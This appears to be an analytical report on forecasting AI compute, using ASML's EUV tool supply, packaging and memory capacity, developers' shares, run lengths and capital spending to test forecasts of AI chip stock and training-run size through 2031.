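By October even the higher plan fell short of demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, saying planned supply for both years "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". ASML was looking for more capacity, especially from 2028, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* says JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also reported that the company was looking for ways to make more than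 110 tools in 2028. Sterling and Vifflin reported for Reuters that Fouquet had promised in April that ASML would avoid becoming a bottleneck "by all possible means".

Patel forecast slow expansion partly for engineering reasons and partly because he thought each company in the supply chain discounts the demand its customers describe. In his view, Nvidia therefore builds a little less than AI developers want, and some suppliers further down build half as much. The machines are as hard to make as they were in March, but the suppliers' expectations have changed.

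The change in plans affects the 2030 bound less than one might expect, because most of the tools already exist or were already planned. The table starts from 275 tools at the beginning of 2026 and uses the earlier figure of 3.5 tools per gigawatt of yearly chip output.

| Deliveries | Tools at the end of 2030 | Yearly output if AI used every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 65 a year throughout | 600 | 171 GW |
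| Patel's path, rising to 100 a year | 705 | 201 GW |
| ASML's July plans, then 110 a year | 755 | 216 GW |
| ASML's July plans, then 30% more every year | 864 | 247 GW |

Deliveries in 2030 differ almost threefold between the top and bottom rows, but the bound differs by only 44%. The gap widens quickly after 2030, when ASML would be adding enough tools each year to raise annual output by 19 GW in the top row and 53 GW in the bottom row. A count of EUV tools is therefore a fairly stable guide to AI compute in 2030 but a poor guide to the level at which it will eventually saturate.

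ASML's plans can also turn out too high. In 2022 it raised its target for 2025 from about 70 low-NA tools to 90, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML looking to squeeze even more systems from supply chain*. It expects to ship only about 65 in 2026. Bits&Chips reported that Peter Wennink, then chief executive, justified the higher target by saying that customers were sharing much longer-term plans. Fouquet gives nearly the same reason now. The 2027 figure is firmer because customers have ordered almost all of that capacity and, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, have begun making down payments. Morningstar's analysts still expect ASML's growth to slow in 2029 and 2030, and in their pessimistic scenario, sales stall for two years while chipmakers absorb the new machines.

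### The parts that take years

ASML can make more tools without more floor space if it builds each one faster. It is shortening its build cycle from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). If the number of tools under construction stays the same, the shorter cycle alone raises output by 38 to 47%. That would cover the 30% increase for 2027 and part of the 2028 increase, but not the full 69% that the two increases add up to. Fouquet told analysts that both increases fit within ASML's existing buildings.

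The optics are harder to speed up. Carl Zeiss SMT, ASML's only supplier of EUV mirrors, can build the complete optical columns at just two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar, and ASML's annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on how many systems ASML can make. Patel thinks each tool needs about 18 mirrors. If so, Zeiss would have to make nearly 2,000 a year for 110 tools, up from about 1,200 in 2026.

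Zeiss broke ground on its Oberkochen expansion in 2022, and staff moved into the first building in July 2026. That building is for offices, and the others will follow in stages (Wiley Industry News, 2026). *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that EUV mirrors take months to produce and that Zeiss has held up EUV production twice, first when chipmakers adopted the technology in volume and again during the pandemic. A Zeiss executive said the company can expand further if necessary. Zeiss can probably support the increases already announced, but tripling output within three years seems very unlikely.

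ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September. Chipmakers also need factories to house the machines. Patel says that a chip factory takes two to three years to build, so most factories that will use tools delivered in 2029 must be under construction by the end of 2027. Data centres can be built faster, and Amazon has finished them in as little as eight months.

### How much of the capacity goes to AI

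The bound is most sensitive to AI's share of EUV passes. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarises an Enverus estimate that this share was about 20 to 25% in 2025 and will be about 30% by 2030.

Enverus forecasts 25 GW of new AI chips a year in 2030 (range 18 to 35), one-eighth of Patel's 200 GW, which assumes that AI gets every EUV pass. If AI got 30% of passes, Patel's figure would fall to 60 GW, still 2.4 times Enverus's. For 700 tools with a 30% AI share to make only 25 GW, each gigawatt would have to take 8.4 tools, rather than Patel's 3.5.

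Enverus considers advanced packaging the main near-term bottleneck, but a packaging shortage does not explain the remaining gap. The 30% is AI's projected share of EUV passes, so it counts only wafers that go through the EUV tools. Unless chipmakers stockpile wafers that cannot be packaged, the gap must come from lower throughput, more passes per gigawatt or a different definition of a gigawatt.

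| Change to Patel's calculation at a 30% share | Yearly output |
|---|---|
| None | 60 GW |
| Tools run at their 2022 average rate | 34 GW |
| Count only the chips' own power, about half of a data centre's | 30 GW |
| Both | 17 GW |

These figures span almost the same range as Enverus's scenarios. Enverus's press release doesn't define a gigawatt of AI chips, but other forecasts suggest that it means the chips' own power. Patel expects about 20 GW of new data-centre capacity in the United States alone in 2026, and even Gerstner's sceptical forecast for the world in 2027 is about 25 GW. If Enverus meant data-centre power, chip output in 2030 would be no higher than in 2027, even though ASML will have delivered about 300 more tools. Doubling the 25 GW gives 50 GW, close to the 60 GW that Patel's method implies at the same share.

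The 30% is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In a related analysis, Epoch AI estimates that they used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production (3 to 5 nm processors) in 2025. This figure is probably lower than Enverus's because it leaves out memory, smaller chip designers, and the ordinary processors and network switches that surround AI chips.

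By Epoch AI's numbers, AI could still take a lot of chip capacity from phones and PCs. Patel argued in March that this shift was over because Nvidia had already become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. His claim seems too strong, since about 88% of advanced logic went to uses other than AI in 2025, and he acknowledged in the same interview that AI might price out consumer products. Enverus agrees with him that growth will come mainly from new tools.

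Suppose AI keeps about 22.5% of the work of today's 275 tools and chipmakers add 430 more by the end of 2030. AI would need 35% of the new tools' capacity to reach an overall share of 30%, and 68% to reach half. ASML sells about half of its systems by value to memory makers, who produce ordinary memory as well as HBM, and its logic customers are expanding 2 nm production for phones as well as data centres, so its new machines do not go mainly to AI by default. A 50% share by 2030 is possible if AI developers keep outbidding other buyers, but it would require a marked change in who gets the new capacity.

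### Testing the check in Europe 2031

Juijn and colleagues defend their forecast of 373 GW in 2031 by comparing it with EUV-limited output of 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. They assign half of that output to AI.

About 30 GW of compute already existed at the start of 2026, so the forecast needs 343 GW of new compute, or 39 to 44% of total EUV-limited output. If AI's share of that output were 30%, new chips would add 234 to 261 GW and bring the stock to 264 to 291 GW. The forecast would then be about 80 to 110 GW too high. Whether the forecast fits within the EUV bound depends on AI's share, and Juijn and colleagues give no evidence for the 50% they assume.

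An average of 39 to 44% also requires a higher final share, because AI starts from 20 to 25%. If the share rises steadily from 22.5%, and later years count for more because there are more tools, it must reach 51 to 60% by the end of 2031. Reaching the 50% average that Juijn and colleagues assume would take a final share of about 70%.

ASML's higher production plans and faster machines raise the bound. The table below assumes a 30% AI share in every year. Its last row also assumes that new tools are 37% faster than old ones, based on the specifications of the NXE:3800E and the NXE:3600D.

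| EUV supply, 2026 to 2031 | Output if AI used every pass | AI share the forecast needs | Stock in 2031 if no chips retire | Stock if chips last five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues' 700 tools by 2031 | 780–870 GW | 39–44% | 264–291 GW | 210–235 GW |
| ASML's July plans, then 110 tools a year | 930 GW | 37% | 310 GW | 255 GW |
| The same, with faster new tools | 1,110 GW | 31% | 362 GW | 305 GW |

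With both improvements, the forecast almost passes at a 30% share, but only if every chip in use today is still running at the end of 2031. If chips last five years, the forecast fails by almost 70 GW even in the most favourable row.

The figures are also somewhat high because wafers take time to become working chips. Epoch AI estimates that factories finish the processors about 16 weeks before the chips ship, and installation takes another quarter or two. EUV work done in the last seven to ten months of 2031 would therefore add nothing to that year's stock. Shifting the whole calculation back by this delay lowers new output by about a tenth.

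The 373 GW forecast could still be right. EUV tools could easily supply that much if AI's share rose to 60% and owners kept old chips running. But the calculation supports the forecast only if we assume a large AI share, and the published estimate for 2030 is well below the share the forecast needs.

### Memory, packaging and 3 nm wafers

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four large designers used over 90% of the world's HBM supply by value and over 90% of its CoWoS packaging capacity, compared with 12% of advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production that year. More EUV tools in TSMC's logic factories would therefore have done little to raise AI chip output.

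Other buyers have almost no packaging or HBM left for AI chipmakers to take, so AI chip output can grow only as fast as suppliers expand or designers reduce the amount of each used per chip. Epoch AI's collected estimates show that packaging capacity has grown very quickly.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6-fold |
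| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9-fold |

The packaging capacity installed by the end of 2025 would produce about 840,000 wafers in 2026, roughly 40% more than the supply available for 2025's chips. Any output above that depends on new packaging lines. The HBM market also nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but those figures include price changes, so the number of memory chips may have grown more slowly.

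Epoch AI's estimates are less exact than these figures suggest, because it infers chip numbers from company revenue and assumed prices, and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI trusts its yearly figures more than its quarterly ones. For 2025, it gives about a 5% chance that its demand estimate exceeds total supply for HBM, and almost no chance for packaging. Errors of this size couldn't close the gap between more than 90% and 12%.

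HBM also competes with logic for EUV machines. According to ASML's executives, memory makers are replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure on more layers because it is cheaper. Each such layer adds EUV passes per gigawatt and lowers the bound, even if the chips don't change.

Advanced logic could become a constraint once packaging and HBM catch up. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, an output of 60 GW a year would need 3.3 million 3 nm wafers for AI. In 2025 the world made about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers, and about 3.2 to 3.5 million at 3 to 5 nm together. A forecaster who accepts a 30% share of EUV passes is therefore still assuming that, within five years, AI will use about as many 3 nm wafers as the world made at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. Even 25 GW a year would take about as many 3 nm wafers as the world made that year.

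### Ways round the bound

Chipmakers can get more from the tools they have. ASML (2026) reports strong demand for upgrades, many of them software that raises a machine's productivity immediately. New machines are also becoming more productive. Dassen told analysts that the 30% increase in tools for 2027 amounts to about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML will have sold its last NXE:3600Ds.

A stronger light source would add more. Patel mentions an increase from 500 to 1,000 watts, and Zuhair's *ASML set to boost chip output by ramping EUV power* also describes ASML's plan for a kilowatt source, along with concerns about power supply, cooling and hydrogen flow. The speeds quoted earlier for the NXE:3400C imply that the machine spends about 10 seconds moving and aligning each wafer, whatever the dose, and the rest of the time exposing it. At 75 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 48 seconds,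 of which 38 are exposure. Doubling the power would halve the exposure time, cutting the total to 29 seconds and raising output to about 124 wafers an hour, a gain of some 65%. Newer machines will divide their time differently, and chipmakers may use part of the extra light for higher doses to reduce defects.

Memory makers could also return to DUV for some layers if they accepted the cost. If they used no EUV at all, a gigawatt would need about 1.2 million EUV passes instead of 2 million, and the bound would rise by about two-thirds. That would take many more DUV machines and processing steps, and ASML is already trying to raise its output of the most advanced DUV machines by 30% in 2027.

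High-NA tools also add to the total, since ASML's figures of 65, 85 and 110 count only low-NA machines. Intel now uses them on some layers of a processor it sells in volume, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). ASML sold only one High-NA system in the second quarter of 2026, so these tools are unlikely to change the total much before 2030.

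The most contested alternative is making AI chips at 7 nm, which manufacturers can do with DUV machines alone. In the March interview, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as the newer B100. He added that part of the gap comes from the B100's newer design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy, and suggested that older factories might add 50 or 100 GW.

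Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if compute became valuable enough, but that comparing raw speeds understates how far older chips fall behind. Large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let one chip do more of the work. At 100 tokens a second, he says, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the previous Hopper generation by about 20 times on two large Chinese models, far more than the difference in their raw speeds.

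Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing technology, so his example does not measure how much performance would be lost by returning to 7 nm. The gain came from design and networking, and some of those improvements could carry over to a 7 nm chip. The objection is also weaker for forecasts in gigawatts, because 7 nm production could push the stock in gigawatts above the EUV bound while adding much less useful computing.

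### Earlier bottlenecks

Limits that looked decisive in recent years did not stop growth. Packaging was the main limit in 2023, but packaging capacity then grew almost fivefold in two years. A forecast that treated the 2023 capacity as a ceiling would have been wrong within a year. Power supply was a prominent concern in 2024 and 2025. When local grids could not supply enough electricity, developers put gas turbines at the data centres, and Google is now paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

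Packaging capacity rose steeply but continued to limit output. AI chips used over 90% of that capacity in 2025, and Enverus still names packaging as the main near-term bottleneck in 2026.

Patel thinks EUV capacity will grow more slowly than packaging capacity, because packaging is much simpler and nobody can quickly train the specialists who build EUV machines. The figures so far support him. Packaging grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, whereas ASML's most ambitious plan is for low-NA output to grow 1.7-fold between 2026 and 2028. But the EUV limit may not be fixed, since ASML may reach his end-of-decade figure two years early.

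### What passing the check is worth

The EUV bound can rule out forecasts above it but cannot confirm forecasts below it. It would give a strong reason to reject a forecast of 2,000 GW of AI chips by 2031, because no plausible combination of tool deliveries and AI share comes close to that figure. The bound of 780 to 870 GW allows the forecast of 373 GW, but it also allows 100 GW, 700 GW, and all the figures from 297 to 616 GW that follow from other assumptions about 2030.

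Actual output can fall far below a correct bound, as it did in 2025. Chipmakers had roughly 260 EUV tools on average that year, enough at Patel's ratio for about 75 GW of AI chips. But AI used only 20 to 25% of the EUV passes, and packaging and memory limited output. Checking a forecast against the EUV bound at the start of 2025 would therefore not have caught a fourfold overestimate.

The range of 780 to 870 GW assumes a typical tool speed, so it is not a strict upper bound. If every tool matched the best weekly rate ASML has reported, output would be about 80% higher, near 1,500 GW. A true limit requires the highest plausible value for every factor, and such a limit would exclude very little. Halving the total to account for AI's share makes the check stricter, but the result is then an estimate, and the one-half share needs evidence.

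Direct evidence would be more useful than another comparison with the bound. Enverus recommends that analysts track five indicators every quarter, including EUV tool orders and the use of packaging capacity. The most useful of the five for deciding between 30 and 50% is the share of newly installed EUV tools that goes into lines making AI chips and their memory. An average near two-thirds through 2030 would make the assumption in *Europe 2031* credible, while an average near one-third would leave the 2031 stock closer to 280 GW than to 373 GW.

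## From world chip supply to the largest training runs

Even a perfect forecast of the world stock in 2031 would leave the size of the largest training run open, because no developer uses all the world's chips and none trains a single model on all the chips it has. The number of calculations in a run is

FLOP = world stock × developer's share × fraction given to the run × duration × chip speed × utilisation

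If the stock is in H100-equivalents, Dean's figures supply the last two factors, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A developer with 10% of them that put a fifth of its chips on one run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform

16 million × 0.10 × 0.20 × 8.64 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is close to the New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. The fifth and the 100 days are round assumptions, so the match shows only that they are plausible.

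The largest training run can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while because the share, the fraction and the duration can all rise, but none of the three can rise forever.

### A slowing stock and a steady run

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips follows a logistic curve that starts with threefold growth a year and has a ceiling of 800 million H100-equivalents. The leading developer wants its largest run to grow fourfold a year. It can get at most 30% of the world's compute, put at most 40% of that on one run, and train for at most 250 days. All these numbers are illustrative.

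| Run starts at end of | World stock (millions) | Stock growth | Developer's share | Fraction in the run | Days | Largest run (FLOP) | Run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | | 10% | 20% | 100 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | |
| 2026 | 46 | 2.9× | 12% | 20% | 115 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.0× |
| 2027 | 124 | 2.7× | 15% | 22% | 125 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 4.0× |
| 2028 | 284 | 2.3× | 20% | 24% | 150 | 7.1 × 10²⁸ | 4.0× |
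| 2029 | 499 | 1.8× | 25% | 33% | 200 | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 4.0× |
| 2030 | 666 | 1.3× | 30% | 40% | 250 | 6.9 × 10²⁹ | 2.4× |
| 2031 | 750 | 1.1× | 30% | 40% | 250 | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.1× |

The stock passes its inflection point in mid-2029, but the run that starts at the end of that year still follows the earlier exponential trend. A 2025 forecast that assumed runs would grow in step with the stock would by then be too low by a factor of eight. In 2030 the developer reaches all three limits, and a year later its runs can grow only as fast as the stock. Extending the runs' own trend from 2029 to 2031 would give a forecast that is too high by a factor of almost six.

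Runs can also grow more slowly than the stock, as happened between Grok 4 and Astra if Astra is the largest run of 2026.

### The developers' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half. Both companies' compute grew faster than the world stock during 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.19 million a year later, a 5.7-fold rise. Anthropic's growth rate is less certain than OpenAI's, because the 2024 estimate is based on its cloud spending and the 2025 estimate on its power capacity, and its spending grew only 2.7-fold.

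If a developer grows faster than the world, the time until it reaches a given maximum share is

years = ln(maximum share / present share) / ln(developer's growth / world's growth)

Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world stock triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world stock.

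Dylan Patel expects the share to rise faster. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimates that the two companies will take about 30% of the compute that comes online in 2026 and 40 to 50% in 2027. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. If the two companies started with about 4 GW of the world's 30, they would have about a fifth of the world's gigawatts at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. Even if they took 75% of the 2028 additions, they would have only about half at the end of that year. Patel says they will have most of the compute because newer chips do more work per watt.

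He doubts that they could buy 70 to 80% of the 2028 additions at close to today's prices. Compute now costs them about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, and he thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million to outbid everyone else. They can already afford some of this. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

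A developer's share of the world's chips can also jump without any new chips. Anthropic agreed this year to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter of the computing capacity of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

### How much of a developer's compute one run takes

Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that never reach the public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million, roughly 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill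 in 2024. A run that takes a fifth of a developer's chips for 100 days uses 5.5% of a year's compute, so the share assumed in the example above is about right.

Patel estimates that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about two months and used less than 200 megawatts, roughly 10% of the 2 GW or so that Anthropic had at the time. With GB200 chips, 200 megawatts would power about 240,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months of training.

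A developer could therefore raise its largest run severalfold without more chips, though it may not want to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who argues that developers need experiments to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long run. The article also notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models. The fraction of compute that goes to the largest run is a business decision that chip forecasts don't include.

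### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

The training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The estimated practical limit on training time is 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2), and the trend reaches it around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

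The limit exists because a developer that starts early has to use older chips and methods. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date and the run lasts T years. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, the useful compute is proportional to

T × exp(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chip price-performance 1.35-fold, r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, and T is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to sixfold a year, which gives a limit of 12 months at the low end and under six at the high end. Faster research therefore shortens the longest sensible run.

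If duration stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. If Patel is right that Anthropic trained Mythos for two months, that run was far below the limit on duration, so the limit may not restrict the largest runs as early as 2027.

### Lead times

Larger purchases of compute take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and waiting for a new chip factory, once the investment reaches $300 billion, takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Longer lead times delay investors' returns, so investors commit to the next round of spending later.

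In 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but growing lead times would delay it to around 2035. The delay is longer than the two years one might expect for a less than hundredfold increase because each round waits for the one before it. A simple reconstruction gives the same dates. It starts in mid-2025 and grows in 2.2-fold steps, with the first step lasting a year and each later step lasting about four months longer than the one before.

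| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|
| None | late 2030 |
| 4 months | early 2032 |
| 8 months | mid-2033 |
| 12 months | late 2034 |

Epoch AI considers four months plausible, so the delay could be a little over one year instead of four. The evidence since then does not yet support any delay. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, whereas the forecast had growth falling below 2.2-fold. Renting finished data centres avoids much of the wait, and xAI built Colossus in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Builders may run out of such shortcuts at ten times the present scale.

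Epoch AI applied this argument to a developer's whole stock of compute. It expected training runs to keep growing at their fivefold pace for another one or two years by using a larger fraction of that stock.

### What Epoch AI expects in 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
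|---|---|
| Electric power, with sites linked across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data through the chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The conclusion was that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but chips should be four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic should double efficiency again, and training should last three times as long. It would therefore need only about 200 times the power, or 6 GW.

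To check whether one developer could obtain that much, Epoch AI assumed that the United States would have 30 GW of AI data centres in 2030, and that the largest company would have 33% of it and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW. The country will probably pass 30 GW this year if it had half of the world's capacity at the start of 2026 and receives the 70% of new capacity that Patel estimates. Patel's additions imply about 270 GW worldwide at the end of 2029, when 6 GW would be little more than 2% of the total. The original forecast was far too low on supply, so a run now needs far less than a quarter of that supply to reach the forecast size.

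Later projections are of about the same scale. *Scaling Intelligence*, a paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030 and that run length will grow by only 10 to 20% a year. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, expects runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters that cost over $100 billion. Runs would have to grow 3.2-fold a year from nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to reach 10²⁹ in 2030, and 3.8-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹. Both rates are below the recent fivefold trend, so these projections already allow for some slowdown.

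### Money and Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that growth in training compute will slow because of the cost of a single training system. The chips used for GPT-4 in 2022 could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the system that OpenAI was to have at Abilene in 2026 would perform about 1.1 × 10²¹, which is growth of 3.55 times a year. Such systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35 times as much each year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he considers out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

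Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years. A commenter estimated about 1.55-fold a year by multiplying 1.3-fold growth in chip production by 1.2-fold growth in efficiency. Nesov accepted that figure as roughly plausible and moved the date for the second 2,000-fold rise from 2050 to 2045. He expects a bust in the early 2030s and then a recovery from a lower level, and he does not consider the whole scenario the most likely future.

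The date when fast growth ends is not very sensitive to the spending limit. Doubling the limit from $140 billion to $280 billion delays it by only about ten months, and raising the limit to $1 trillion delays it by 2.3 years. Patel forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each use about 17 GW at the end of 2027. At $50 billion a gigawatt, each fleet would cost about $850 billion, though the companies would rent most of it. If Patel is right, Nesov's limit was too low, but the next few doublings will still be hard to finance.

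Capital spending is already straining the largest companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). TrendForce forecasts that spending by nine cloud companies will rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P expects six of the largest companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

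AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the spending TrendForce forecasts would buy about 2.7 times as much new compute in 2026 as in 2025, and about 2.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2026. That would be a mild slowdown in 2027 from the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, although TrendForce has already raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth from 50%.

Patel's firm models about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, of which companies would have to borrow about $5 trillion. He expects that much borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone, and says political opposition to data centres could slow construction further. Adding 100 GW in one year would cost about $5 trillion, almost 5% of today's world output.

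### Named causes and an assumed ceiling

The logistic equation has a ceiling but no explanation of why growth would level off there. Every forecast in this table includes a reason for the slowdown, except the logistic reconstructed from *Europe 2031*.

| Forecast | Quantity | Cause of the slowdown | When | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Europe 2031* logistic | World stock in GW | The ceiling in the equation | Inflection in 2029 or 2030 | Falls to zero |
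| Epoch AI, developers' shares | Compute of OpenAI and Anthropic | No spare compute left to take over | About 2028 to 2031 | Same as the world stock |
| Epoch AI, run length | Largest run | Older chips and methods in long runs | About 2027 | About 3.6-fold a year, unless chips make up the gap |
| Epoch AI, lead times | One developer's stock | Longer construction | Gradually, from 2025 | Trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 |
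| Nesov | Largest training system | Spending | 2028 to 2029 | 1.4- to 1.55-fold a year |

Most of the dates fall between 2027 and 2031, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts concern different quantities, and in the worked example, growth in the largest run slowed well after growth in the chip stock. The forecasts also share inputs. Nesov and Epoch AI both assume that price-performance improves 1.35- to 1.4-fold a year, and both base their spending growth of 2.2- to 2.35-fold on one or two years of data. If spending rises faster, as OpenAI's did in 2026, both sets of dates will change.

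The forecasts differ most about what happens after the slowdown. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, whereas growth of 1.4-fold a year multiplies compute 29-fold in ten years. Much of this difference disappears if the logistic is in gigawatts, because the compute from each gigawatt would rise 19- to 29-fold over the same ten years if chip efficiency kept improving at recent rates. A logistic fitted directly to H100-equivalents leaves no room for this extra growth, so its forecast for the late 2030s would be far lower than Nesov's.

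Many inputs to the models that name causes are also extrapolated trends. Nesov estimates spending growth from two training systems, one of which was unfinished when he wrote. Epoch AI projects rising lead times from a line through a handful of rough estimates, and its limit on run length depends on algorithms continuing to improve about threefold a year. Its 2030 power estimate assumes that chip efficiency and run length will keep growing as they have in the past.

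These inputs are still easier to test than a logistic ceiling, because analysts can measure spending, shares and run lengths every year. For example, OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 was evidence against the lead-time forecast within about a year.
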